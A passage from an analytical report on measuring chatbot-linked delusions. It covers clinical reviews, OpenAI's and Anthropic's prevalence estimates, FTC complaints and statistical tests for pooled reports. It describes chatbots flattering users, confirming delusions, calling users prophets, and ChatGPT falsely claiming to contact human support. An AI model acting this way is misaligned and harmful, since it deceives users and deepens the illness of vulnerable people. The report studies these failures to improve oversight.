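Other specialists had seen few such cases. Torous never got the wave of patients he expected, and University of Michigan Health's *AI and psychosis* quotes a psychosis specialist who had not yet treated anyone whose trigger involved a chatbot. These reports are consistent with the others if cases are rare. At Vanderbilt's rate, a clinician with 500 typical mental health patients would have about a 6% chance of having seen at least one case. Sheffield specializes in treating delusions, so she would naturally see more.

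### Reviews in medical journals

Two much-publicized papers in medical journals reviewed existing material. One, *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, appeared in *Lancet Psychiatry* and was covered by the journalist Rachel Sim. In it, Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and colleagues analyzed 20 media reports. Morrin and a colleague had already seen patients whose delusions a chatbot had confirmed, but no clinical reports had been published when he began, according to *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, a Romanian news article from Știrile ProTV.

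Morrin distinguishes grandiose, romantic and paranoid delusions, and thinks flattering replies particularly encourage grandiose ones. In many of the reports, the chatbot used mystical language or implied that the user had special spiritual importance. Like James MacCabe, Morrin prefers a term that covers only delusions, and his choice is "AI-associated delusions". Israel National News, however, writes that chatbots appeared to intensify users' hallucinations.

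The review usefully describes what the stories have in common. But its sources are newspaper stories rather than clinical evidence, even though a medical journal published it, so it leaves out any family history or drug use that a reporter missed.

*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, October 2, 2026) reports on a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London, and also draws on existing research. It takes a broader view of the possible harms, including addiction-like attachment and self-harm, and covers companion apps such as Replika as well as general chatbots. It also acknowledges possible benefits, such as a short-term reduction in loneliness. The headline says that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, but the article says only that researchers have linked heavy use to such harm.

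### The same patient in several totals

One person can appear in several counts even when each count is correct. Brooks was the subject of a New York Times article, is suing OpenAI and helps run a support group, so adding up press cases, lawsuits and group members would count him three times. Sheffield had seen seven patients with chatbot-related delusions at Vanderbilt by the end of 2025, and some or all of them are probably among the 28 in her later study.

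Studies also get counted twice. Olsen and colleagues first published their 38 cases as a preprint, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, and later in a journal. Telegraph India mentions 11 Danish cases. These are the patients with delusions among the 38, but a reader who finds both numbers might add them and get 49. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists the Danish study as an incident in *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* has a table of numbered cases that includes an expert commentary as "Case 21" and a literature review as "Case 22".

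Measuring the overlap would do more than correct the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers list 50 people, clinics list 40, and 10 people are on both lists. There are then 80 different people, not 90. Ecologists who count animals in the wild would go further and estimate the whole population, including those on neither list:

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m = 50 · 40 / 10 = 200

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect anyone's chance of being on the other. A support group that introduces its members to reporters breaks this assumption, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Matching the lists is also difficult when hospitals remove names to protect patients.

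### Do chatbots cause psychosis?

Some psychiatrists suspect that people who are already becoming ill talk to chatbots about their new ideas. Ms. A's second episode and the small number of catalysts at Vanderbilt both fit this view. According to Știrile ProTV, many researchers think AI is unlikely to cause delusions in people who were not already vulnerable.

Others point to patients with no history of mental illness, such as the Danish student and the woman worried about her purchase, whose delusions closely followed heavy chatbot use. Pierre told The New York Times that the idea that all these delusions were going to happen anyway "just doesn't hold water". He and his colleagues also cite Ms. A's chat logs to argue that ChatGPT helped form her delusions and was not just what they were about.

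When psychosis follows heavy ChatGPT use, the timing is weaker evidence that the chatbot caused it than it seems. Up to 3% of people develop a psychotic disorder during their lives, according to Telegraph India. If these illnesses began at an even rate over 50 years, up to 480,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would fall ill each year, or roughly 9,000 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Some would have been using ChatGPT heavily just before they fell ill.

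But coincidence can't explain what the chatbot wrote. A chatbot that keeps agreeing all night with someone's developing delusion can make the illness worse without having started it. Most psychiatrists on both sides accept that this is possible. They mainly disagree about whether chatbots can make someone ill who would otherwise have stayed well, and a developer has good reason to reduce sycophancy whichever side is right.

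### Studies that could separate the explanations

Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Live Science that in an individual case it may be hard to tell whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one that was already emerging. Asking more patients afterwards won't help much, because heavy chatbot use around the time of the first symptoms is consistent with both explanations.

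Dated messages could help establish the order of events. Karthik Sarma, one of Pierre's coauthors, calls the question a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, which describes a UCSF and Stanford study of patients' chat logs. Comparing the logs with medical records could show whether strange ideas appeared in a patient's own messages before the chatbot encouraged them. Researchers could also compare each patient's chatbot use shortly before the illness with their use months earlier. This would rule out family history as an explanation for any difference, but not a bout of insomnia.

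A slower but more convincing study would follow people at high risk of psychosis from before they fall ill. Researchers could record their chatbot use, sleep and symptoms every week and see which changed first. They would have to be careful about statistically adjusting for lost sleep, because chatting all night may cause it. If so, the adjustment would hide part of the harm.

Population records can also help test whether chatbots cause illness in people who would have stayed well or only give delusions a new subject. If they cause illness, the number of first episodes should rise when a more sycophantic model comes out; otherwise it should stay the same. But the effect may be too small to detect. The Danish search found only 11 patients with worsened delusions in almost three years, and a change in cannabis use could easily have a larger effect on the number of first episodes.

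A randomized trial could avoid many of these problems. Assigning anyone a flattering chatbot would be unethical, for the reason Mehta and colleagues give, but hospitals could offer a random half of the chatbot users leaving their wards a plan to limit their use, then compare relapses between the two groups. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* already suggests restricting access during acute illness. Such a trial would test whether chatbots worsen an existing illness. Testing whether they cause one in healthy people would be far harder because, at the rate assumed above, only about 60 of 100,000 participants would have a first episode each year.

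## Estimates from the companies' own usage data

Only the company that runs a chatbot can count its users and search all their conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. In January 2026, Anthropic released a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude.

### OpenAI's estimates

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The table also lists OpenAI's estimates for two other groups and the improvements the company claimed for a new version of GPT-5.

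| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Drop in undesired replies since GPT-4o, on clinicians' ratings | Drop since the August 2025 version of GPT-5, in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% | 65% |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% | about 80% |

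OpenAI's estimates cover a week, although the New York Times article that Telegraph India reprinted applies the first two user percentages to a month. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning. The monthly total would also be about 1.2 million if the same people had such conversations every week, but about 5 million if different people had them each week. The Times's wording therefore probably makes the problem look smaller than OpenAI's estimate implies.

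OpenAI sorted conversations using detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe warning signs and good and bad replies. The guide for psychosis and mania also covers milder signals such as isolated delusions, but the 0.07% refers to possible emergencies, so a man who is calmly convinced that he has discovered a new kind of mathematics might not count. Attachment counts if it seems to come at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. One person can appear in several rows, so the rows can't be added up.

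OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a new total of 900 million weekly users but no new percentages. In August 2026, WXXI News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* still applied the October percentage to those 900 million, which comes to 1.35 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning. That figure assumes the percentage stayed the same while ChatGPT gained 100 million users.

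OpenAI has published newer test scores from long simulated conversations about self-harm. Its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of replies, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. These scores measure replies to simulated users, so they don't change the estimates of how many real users are in distress.

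### How clinicians judged the replies

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI by writing ideal replies or rating the models' replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies in difficult conversations and found that the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o.

The raters agreed on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time. If half of the replies were undesired, two raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, so kappa would be between .42 and .54. The Stanford annotators did slightly better on the donated chats. A different psychiatrist would therefore judge some of the remaining undesired replies acceptable.

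The larger drops of 65% to 80% in real use have a different baseline because they compare two versions of GPT-5 released less than two months apart. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% between versions. But OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This selection probably accounts for part of the difference, as with the excerpts in *DelusionEval*.

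OpenAI also did not publish the rate of undesired replies in real use, only how far it fell. A 65% drop could be from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania received one relevant reply a week, about 19,600 undesired replies a week would remain in the first case and 1,960 in the second.

### Why false alarms matter so much

OpenAI's software has to find a few hundred people among every million, and at that scale even a very accurate classifier makes many mistakes. Suppose that 0.07% of users are true cases, that the classifier catches 90% of them, and that it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These error rates are assumptions. A million users would include 700 true cases, and the classifier would catch 630. It would also flag 999 of the other 999,300 people, so about 39% of its flags would be correct:

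share of flags that are correct = s · p / (s · p + f · (1 − p)) = 630 / 1,629 ≈ 39%

Here p is the true share of cases, s is the share of cases that the classifier catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. The result depends heavily on f:

| False-alarm rate | People flagged per million | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,623 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 1,629 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 730 | 86% |
| 0.001% | 640 | 98% |

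At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, anyone who simply counted the flags would report 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share.

The same arithmetic can estimate the true share of users from the share flagged. If OpenAI's software flagged 0.07% of users, the true share is (0.07% − f) / (s − f), where s is the share of real cases the software catches and f is its false-alarm rate. With s still at 90%, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% gives a true share of 0.067%, or about 530,000 of 800 million users. A rate of 0.05% gives 0.022%, or about 180,000. At a rate of 0.07%, false alarms alone could account for all the flags.

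A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per user is easy to reach, even when the software rarely errs on a single message. If it checks messages one at a time and wrongly flags one in 100,000, someone who sends 100 innocent messages in a week has about a 0.1% chance of being flagged that week, and a novelist writing a paranoid character would have a much higher chance.

OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and that small differences in method can change its numbers significantly. It did not give the rate of false positives or missed cases with its estimates, or say whether it had corrected for these errors.

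### Users in distress and replies that make things worse

A propensity flaw is measured by how often ChatGPT's replies make things worse for people who are psychotic, manic or suicidal. Even a perfect count of users with signs of psychosis would not measure this, because many people would be in these states even if ChatGPT did not exist, and some of them would write to any chatbot. The drop in undesired replies is a closer measure, but a reply is undesired if it does not fully comply with OpenAI's guides. Such a reply could encourage a delusion, or it could be kind and sensible but omit something the guides require.

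A share of all conversations also depends on the users' condition, not just the model's behavior. If users of one chatbot express a delusion in 1 of 100 conversations and the chatbot endorses it a tenth of the time, the company would find endorsed delusions in 1 of 1,000 conversations. Another company would find the same share if its users expressed a delusion in only 1 of 1,000 conversations but its chatbot endorsed every one. The second chatbot would be ten times as likely to endorse a delusion when a user expresses one.

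### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful replies as well as vulnerable users. They analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. By disempowerment they mean that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what a person values or does next, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three forms:

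- Reality distortion: Claude's replies could give the user false beliefs. A severe case is one where Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- Value judgment distortion: the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong. In a severe case, the user does this systematically.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions or has Claude write personal messages. In a severe case, this covers many decisions in several areas of life.

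A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form of disempowerment. To protect users' privacy, a tool called Clio summarized groups of similar conversations, and the researchers read the summaries.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic reported in a post on the study that the rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and about 1 in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues also rated the users' circumstances and found severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations. Like OpenAI's 0.07%, that figure reflects how often users were in trouble and doesn't show whether the chatbot's replies hurt them.

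The 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users with certain symptoms in a week, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude gave certain replies. Their figure is closer to a propensity, but it is still a share of all conversations. Knowing how Claude responds to delusions would also require counting the conversations in which a user expressed a delusion and Claude disagreed.

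The figure also covers more than delusional spirals. In Anthropic's example of a severe case, Claude confirms without caveats that a user has a rare disease. The most common subject of moderate or severe reality distortion was what other people were thinking or feeling, as when Claude declares that someone's ex-boyfriend is a narcissist.

Some of the severe cases resemble the spirals that users and relatives have described. In one group of conversations, Claude told people that they were prophets or divine beings, with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy". In another, it treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of organized stalking. Claude mostly agreed with users' existing beliefs and seldom invented anything. Its approval led many users to make larger claims, so the distortion usually grew during the conversation.

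In 0.048% of conversations, the user also seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. Some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Sharma and colleagues consider this figure a lower bound, because people may act on a belief without telling Claude. But some of the evidence is remarks like "this makes so much sense", which people also write when they have learned something true.

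### How reliable the severity ratings are

More than 95% of Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The test also accepts a "severe" rating when a human chose "moderate". This matters because moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, at 1 in 245 conversations. If Opus had rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, those cases would make up roughly half of the 0.076% of conversations rated severe.

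The initial screening caused errors in the other direction by missing just over a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any measure. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

The rates also vary with what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where disempowerment potential was very rare. If none of the severe cases came from those conversations, the severe rate among the rest would be about 0.13%, or 1 in 790. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

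### An increase over time, and good ratings from users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look further back, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

The rates climbed over several months and did not jump when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. People may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude. Fewer people may also have complained about basic mistakes as the models improved, which would raise the share of other feedback. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Anthropic says that its newer models are less sycophantic. If so, a change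 in who gives feedback, or in what people discuss, probably accounts for much of the increase.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. They did so less often than average when they appeared to have acted against their own values or judgment. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote, then told it things like "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations well, presumably because they still believed them.

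This is a strong reason to distrust thumbs-up ratings, both as a way to detect flaws and as a training signal. OpenAI used them as a training signal in the April 2025 update. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more skeptical reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts that invited it to take over a user's judgment. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering, so on these prompts at least, the preference model did little to discourage the behavior.

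### Anthropic's three bugs

Users can notice a fault that a company misses in its own data, as happened earlier at Anthropic. In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. By late August there were so many that it investigated, and it found three bugs in the systems that run Claude.

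Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) identifies three bugs as the cause. The first, starting on August 5, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long texts, where the answers were worse. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the third could make Claude overlook the most probable next word.

The misrouting initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the misrouting, which affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. In a notice on its status page, which Willison quoted on September 9, Anthropic had mentioned only "a small percentage" of requests. A small share of requests can still affect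 a large share of users. Because follow-up messages often went to the same wrong server, some users were affected far more than others.

The complaints were right, but they seemed to contradict each other because the bugs had different symptoms and many users saw nothing unusual. Anthropic's tests missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. This kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

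Sycophancy is harder to measure than a routing error. Once Anthropic knew about the misrouting, it could count the affected requests, because each request either reached the right kind of server or didn't. Server logs don't show whether a compliment was deserved, so someone has to judge the conversation, and the same privacy rules limit who can read it.

### Unaudited figures and outside access

Companies choose which conversations count as sensitive, which replies count as bad, and which results to publish. OpenAI is also defending lawsuits in which its figures could become evidence.

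OpenAI's first report on teenage users, from October 2026, found that in nearly half of the teen conversations where ChatGPT suggested a break, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Without the same figure for similar conversations that had no reminder, we can't tell whether the reminders had any effect. That day the nonprofit Common Sense Media published its own test, in which ChatGPT for Teens often alerted parents late, or never, when teen accounts discussed suicide or eating disorders. OpenAI objected that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough. The test needed only a dozen or so accounts, but it could not show how many real teenagers were affected.

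Only the companies have the data to calculate rates, and unaudited estimates are better than none. A company trying to hide a problem would be unlikely to report that over a million of its users show signs of suicidal planning every week, or that disempowerment seems to be increasing, so the prevalence estimates are believable as rough magnitudes. OpenAI's claims of improvement deserve more suspicion, since it wrote the standard, chose the cases and left out the starting rates. Its models probably still improved, because outside researchers whom Digital Trends mentions also found newer models safer than GPT-4o.

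Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts, so another company could apply the same definitions to its own conversations. The International Conference on Machine Learning included *Who's in Charge?* in its 2026 program. Peer reviewers can question a method, but they don't normally check it against private conversations.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, use their own questions to analyze about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude. Outsiders can therefore measure rates if a company allows it. However, the teams received only categories and percentages, and Anthropic admits that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The teams tested their questions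 on a public collection of chats, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Imperial College London audited the project's privacy protections, not the accuracy of the percentages.

A fairly small audit could check the percentages. In the classifier example, independent clinicians could read 400 randomly chosen flagged conversations, one per user, and estimate the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points. They could also judge the chatbot's replies, which would provide the missing rate of harmful replies, at least for the cases the software catches. Finding the cases it misses would be much harder. Only 70 of the nearly one million unflagged users in the example are true cases, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain one or none.

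## Statistical tests on pooled user reports

Auditors need a company's consent to examine its data, but anyone can complain to a government agency. In 2025, two news outlets used public records requests to get complaints about AI chatbots from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year, according to Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation*. Some people couldn't cancel a subscription, and others were tricked by fake ChatGPT sites. One blamed the chatbot's feeding advice for making a puppy sick.

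Gizmodo printed eight complaints, most of them about mental health. A mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication and telling him his parents were dangerous. A user in Virginia had been awake for more than 24 hours, fearing assassination. Someone in Louisiana accused ChatGPT of inducing a delusion that went on for weeks. Others are harder to classify, such as a complaint from Florida about a spiritual bond that the user later recognized as synthetic. Even if all eight involved delusions, they would be less than 9% of the 93 complaints. But Gizmodo chose which complaints to print and gave no total for delusions, so there could be more among the other 85.

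ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and few people whose chatbot feeds a delusion would think to write to a trade regulator. The mother in Utah did so after failing to find a phone number for OpenAI.

Gizmodo could not verify the complaints because the FTC had removed the names. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* had the same problem with about 200 complaints against OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies. These may include many of the 93. Much of the evidence is missing from the original text, which FedScoop (2025) published. The FTC blacked out the links some people had attached to their conversations. A parent who complained about a chat after a son's funeral had kept screenshots but deleted the conversations. One complaint filed under OpenAI describes a job scam on Telegram that merely used "openai" in a web address.

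Two of the complaints in Gizmodo's article describe conversations on April 3–5 and April 11, 2025, so the sycophantic update that OpenAI released on April 24 can't explain them. In the earlier one, a chronically ill user in Pennsylvania wrote that ChatGPT had falsely claimed to be contacting human support every hour. ChatGPT made a similar false promise to Allan Brooks the following month. The Pennsylvania user complained before Brooks's story was public, so can't have copied it. Two independent accounts of such a specific falsehood are much better evidence of a repeated behavior than two general complaints about manipulation.

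The complaint about April 11 calls itself "testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote at least part of it. If many people have a chatbot draft their complaints, similar wording will be poor evidence that they had similar experiences.

A simple count of mental health complaints about OpenAI would combine people who blame GPT-4o with people who blame its removal. After OpenAI replaced the model in August 2025, one user wrote to the FTC about shaking and being unable to eat, and said that a psychiatrist had adjusted their medication.

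An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency uses complaints to target investigations and inform consumers about fraud trends, but doesn't respond to each one. This is a form of pooling, but its complaint database covers thousands of unrelated businesses and wasn't designed to compare versions of a chatbot.

### Patterns and single cases

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, a standing system that would pool reports about a single AI system. Users' relatives could also file reports. In one sample report, the model has been calling someone's partner a "chosen one" for two weeks.

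The administrator who collects the reports could be the company that runs the AI system, an organization that uses it, or an outsider. The company knows when it changed its model and can restore an earlier version, but it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. An outsider can go to the press or to court, but has little information besides the reports and may run out of money.

Dai and colleagues compare two American systems that treat reports very differently. In one, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no case where patterns in the complaint database led to enforcement or new laws. Academics have found worrying trends in the same complaints, so the bureau could make more use of the data.

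Two federal health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) to look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. A single report of chest pain proves very little, since people also get chest pain without a vaccine. The agencies investigate when they receive an unusual number of similar reports.

Sycophancy needs the second approach, because OpenAI could have given Brooks an apology and a refund without changing the model that had praised his mathematics. Settling individual cases is still worthwhile for the people involved, and a system could do both.

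Outsiders have already gathered this kind of evidence about other algorithms. Mozilla had volunteers install a browser extension, RegretsReporter, to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, especially for people who didn't speak English. Mozilla had no control over the system, and although YouTube responded publicly, it never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

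### From a share of reports to a relative risk

Suppose one version of a model handles 30% of a chatbot's long conversations but accounts for 60% of the reports of delusional spirals. Its over-representation, which is its share of reports divided by its share of long conversations, is 2. This could mean that the version is more dangerous or that its users complain more.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) identifies the assumptions needed to tell the difference. The paper focuses mainly on discrimination, so most of its groups are defined by age, sex or race. But the same calculation works when a group is defined by a batch of medicine, and therefore also when it is defined by a version of a model.

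Call the group G, and suppose it is over-represented by a factor of at least B. Bayes' rule turns the shares into rates:

P(report | G) / P(report) = P(G | report) / P(G) ≥ B

If a million long conversations produce 1,000 reports, the average is one report per 1,000 conversations. A model version with 600 reports from 300,000 conversations has a rate of two per 1,000, twice the average.

The next step separates harm from the habit of reporting it. Let ρ be the number of reports divided by the number of true cases, and ρ_G the same ratio within the group. (This isn't quite the reporting rate, because the reports include false ones.) The chance of a report is then ρ times the chance of harm, so

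P(report | G) / P(report) = (ρ_G / ρ) · P(harm | G) / P(harm)

The last fraction is the relative risk, which is how much more often the group suffers harm than the average. If ρ_G is at most b times ρ, dividing by b gives the result:

relative risk ≥ B / b

With B = 2 and b = 1.25, the version's risk is at least 1.6 times the average. But suppose a newspaper has just published a long article about this version, and many of its users recognize themselves in it. If b could be as high as 3, the bound falls to 0.67, and the reports no longer show whether the version is more or less dangerous than average.

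The reports alone aren't enough to estimate b, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to explain the suspect version's higher report rate. The other versions have 400 reports from 700,000 conversations, so the suspect version gets 3.5 times as many reports per conversation. If it were no more dangerous than the others, its users would have to file 3.5 times as many reports for each true case. An administrator may find that much more plausible in the week after a front-page story than in a quiet month.

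A high relative risk for a model version doesn't show that the version caused the difference. Some people choose an older model because they are attached to it, and they may be at greater risk with any chatbot. Comparing the same users before and after an automatic update would help separate the version's effect from differences between users.

More fundamentally, the test can show that one version is worse than the average, but not that the average is acceptable. If every version feeds delusions equally often, and their users are equally likely to report it, a version with 30% of the use will have about 30% of the reports. B will then be 1 for every version, whether the flaw affects one conversation in a million or one in ten.

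Comparing today's rate of reports with last year's could reveal a problem that affects all versions of a model at once. Vaccine monitors already use historical rates this way. Dai, Gradu and colleagues point out that their formulas don't cover such comparisons, which would need a separate analysis of how reporting habits change over time.

### Testing as reports arrive

The bound of 1.6 treats the version's 60% share of reports as exact. With only ten reports, that share could be due to chance. A version that accounts for 30% of reports in the long run will account for at least six of the first ten about 5% of the time.

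Waiting for a thousand reports would solve this problem, but people could be getting hurt in the meantime. If an administrator instead runs an ordinary 5% test after every report, each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and the administrator will eventually flag even a harmless version.

One of the tests that Dai, Gradu and colleagues use avoids this by treating the evidence as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the group is over-represented by more than B. After each report, the stake changes as follows:

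new stake = old stake · (1 + λ(x − B·s))

Here x is 1 if the report is about the group and 0 otherwise, s is the group's share of use, and λ sets the size of the bet.

Suppose the administrator tests whether the version is over-represented by a factor of more than 1.25, meaning that its share of reports exceeds 37.5%. With λ = 0.96, each report about the version multiplies the stake by 1.6, and every other report multiplies it by 0.64. If the version's true share were exactly 37.5%, the bet would be fair, since 0.375 × 1.6 + 0.625 × 0.64 = 1. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever turning $1 into $100, so the administrator can check the stake after every report without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

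Watching many versions at once requires a higher threshold for each. To keep the total chance of a false alarm below 10% for ten versions, the administrator waits until a version's stake reaches 10 / 0.1 = $100. If the version's true share is 60%, this takes about 45 reports. With 27 of the 45 about the version, the stake is about $105. The actual method usually needs more reports because nobody knows the best λ in advance, so it starts with small bets and adjusts them as reports come in.

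The alarm would mean that the over-representation is probably above 1.25. With b = 1.25, the version would be riskier than average, though not necessarily 1.6 times as risky. The administrator can repeat the test on the same reports with a higher B to find out how large the excess is. The test detects the same over-representation sooner in a widely used version than in a rarely used one.

### Vaccine side effects and mortgage refusals

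Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and limited the total chance of a false alarm to 10%. With B = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. With B = 3, it flagged them on April 5 and May 15, respectively.

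At the time, doctors were noticing myocarditis through individual case studies, and researchers established only later that young men had the highest risk. The replay suggests that a test could have identified this group sooner and from fewer reports.

The test was easier to apply to vaccines than it would be to chatbots. The government published vaccination rates by age and sex, so the researchers could estimate each group's share of vaccinations. They also knew which side effect to look for. They suggest that the early case studies could have prompted someone to run the test, and press stories about delusional spirals could do the same for chatbots. A doctor can confirm myocarditis, but even trained annotators often disagree about whether a message is delusional.

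The mortgage example tests what happens when people report for the wrong reasons. Nobody had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated them from the real 2019 records of about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders. The harm was a refusal despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. They formed 115 groups by race, sex and age, and tried three patterns of reporting:

| Who reports a refusal | Reports until first alarm, B = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports until first alarm, B = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
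|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

These are averages for the betting test over 100 random orderings of the reports. At B = 1.8, one ordering in the first row never produced an alarm. The test found groups with a clearly elevated risk even when most complaints came from people whose finances gave the lender a reason to refuse. Raising B from 1.2 to 1.8 required 11 to 26 times as many reports, so it makes sense to start with a low threshold.

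A faster test, which uses an approximation accurate only for large samples, did worse in one case. With B = 1.6 and mostly unjustified complaints, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the flagged groups had an average relative risk of only 1.05. Reports were concentrated in those groups even though harm was barely more common there. A statistical guarantee about reports extends to harm only if b is reasonably small.

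### False reports and organized campaigns

Users' honest mistakes can make a dangerous version look safer than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 500 out of a million long conversations cause harm, that users report 10% of these, and that they mistakenly report one in 10,000 of the rest. There would be 50 true reports and about 100 false ones. If the suspect version caused 90% of the harm with 30% of the use, it would be three times as risky as the average. But it would have 45 of the true reports and about 30 of the false ones, or half of all reports, so B would be only 1.67.

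If the administrator knew how often each kind of user reports, a second formula from Dai, Gradu and colleagues would recover the rate of harm within the group:

rate of harm = (B − f) / (t − f)

Here t is how often harmed members of the group report, and f is how often unharmed members do, both divided by the average reporting rate for everyone. In this example, t is about 667 and f is about 0.67, which gives 0.15%, the correct rate. Unlike relative risk, this figure could reveal a flaw that all versions share, but t and f can't be estimated from the reports.

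Organized campaigns are more dangerous to the test because they can create a difference where none exists. If a harmless version accounts for 30% of use and 300 of 1,000 reports, 750 coordinated complaints about it would raise its share of reports to 60%. The betting test assumes that reports are independent, and those in a campaign are far from it. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which crowds flood a website with ratings to make a point. The participants may be sincere. In several of the FTC complaints from August 2025, users demand the return of GPT-4o and other older models, and an appeal on a fan forum could easily produce hundreds more.

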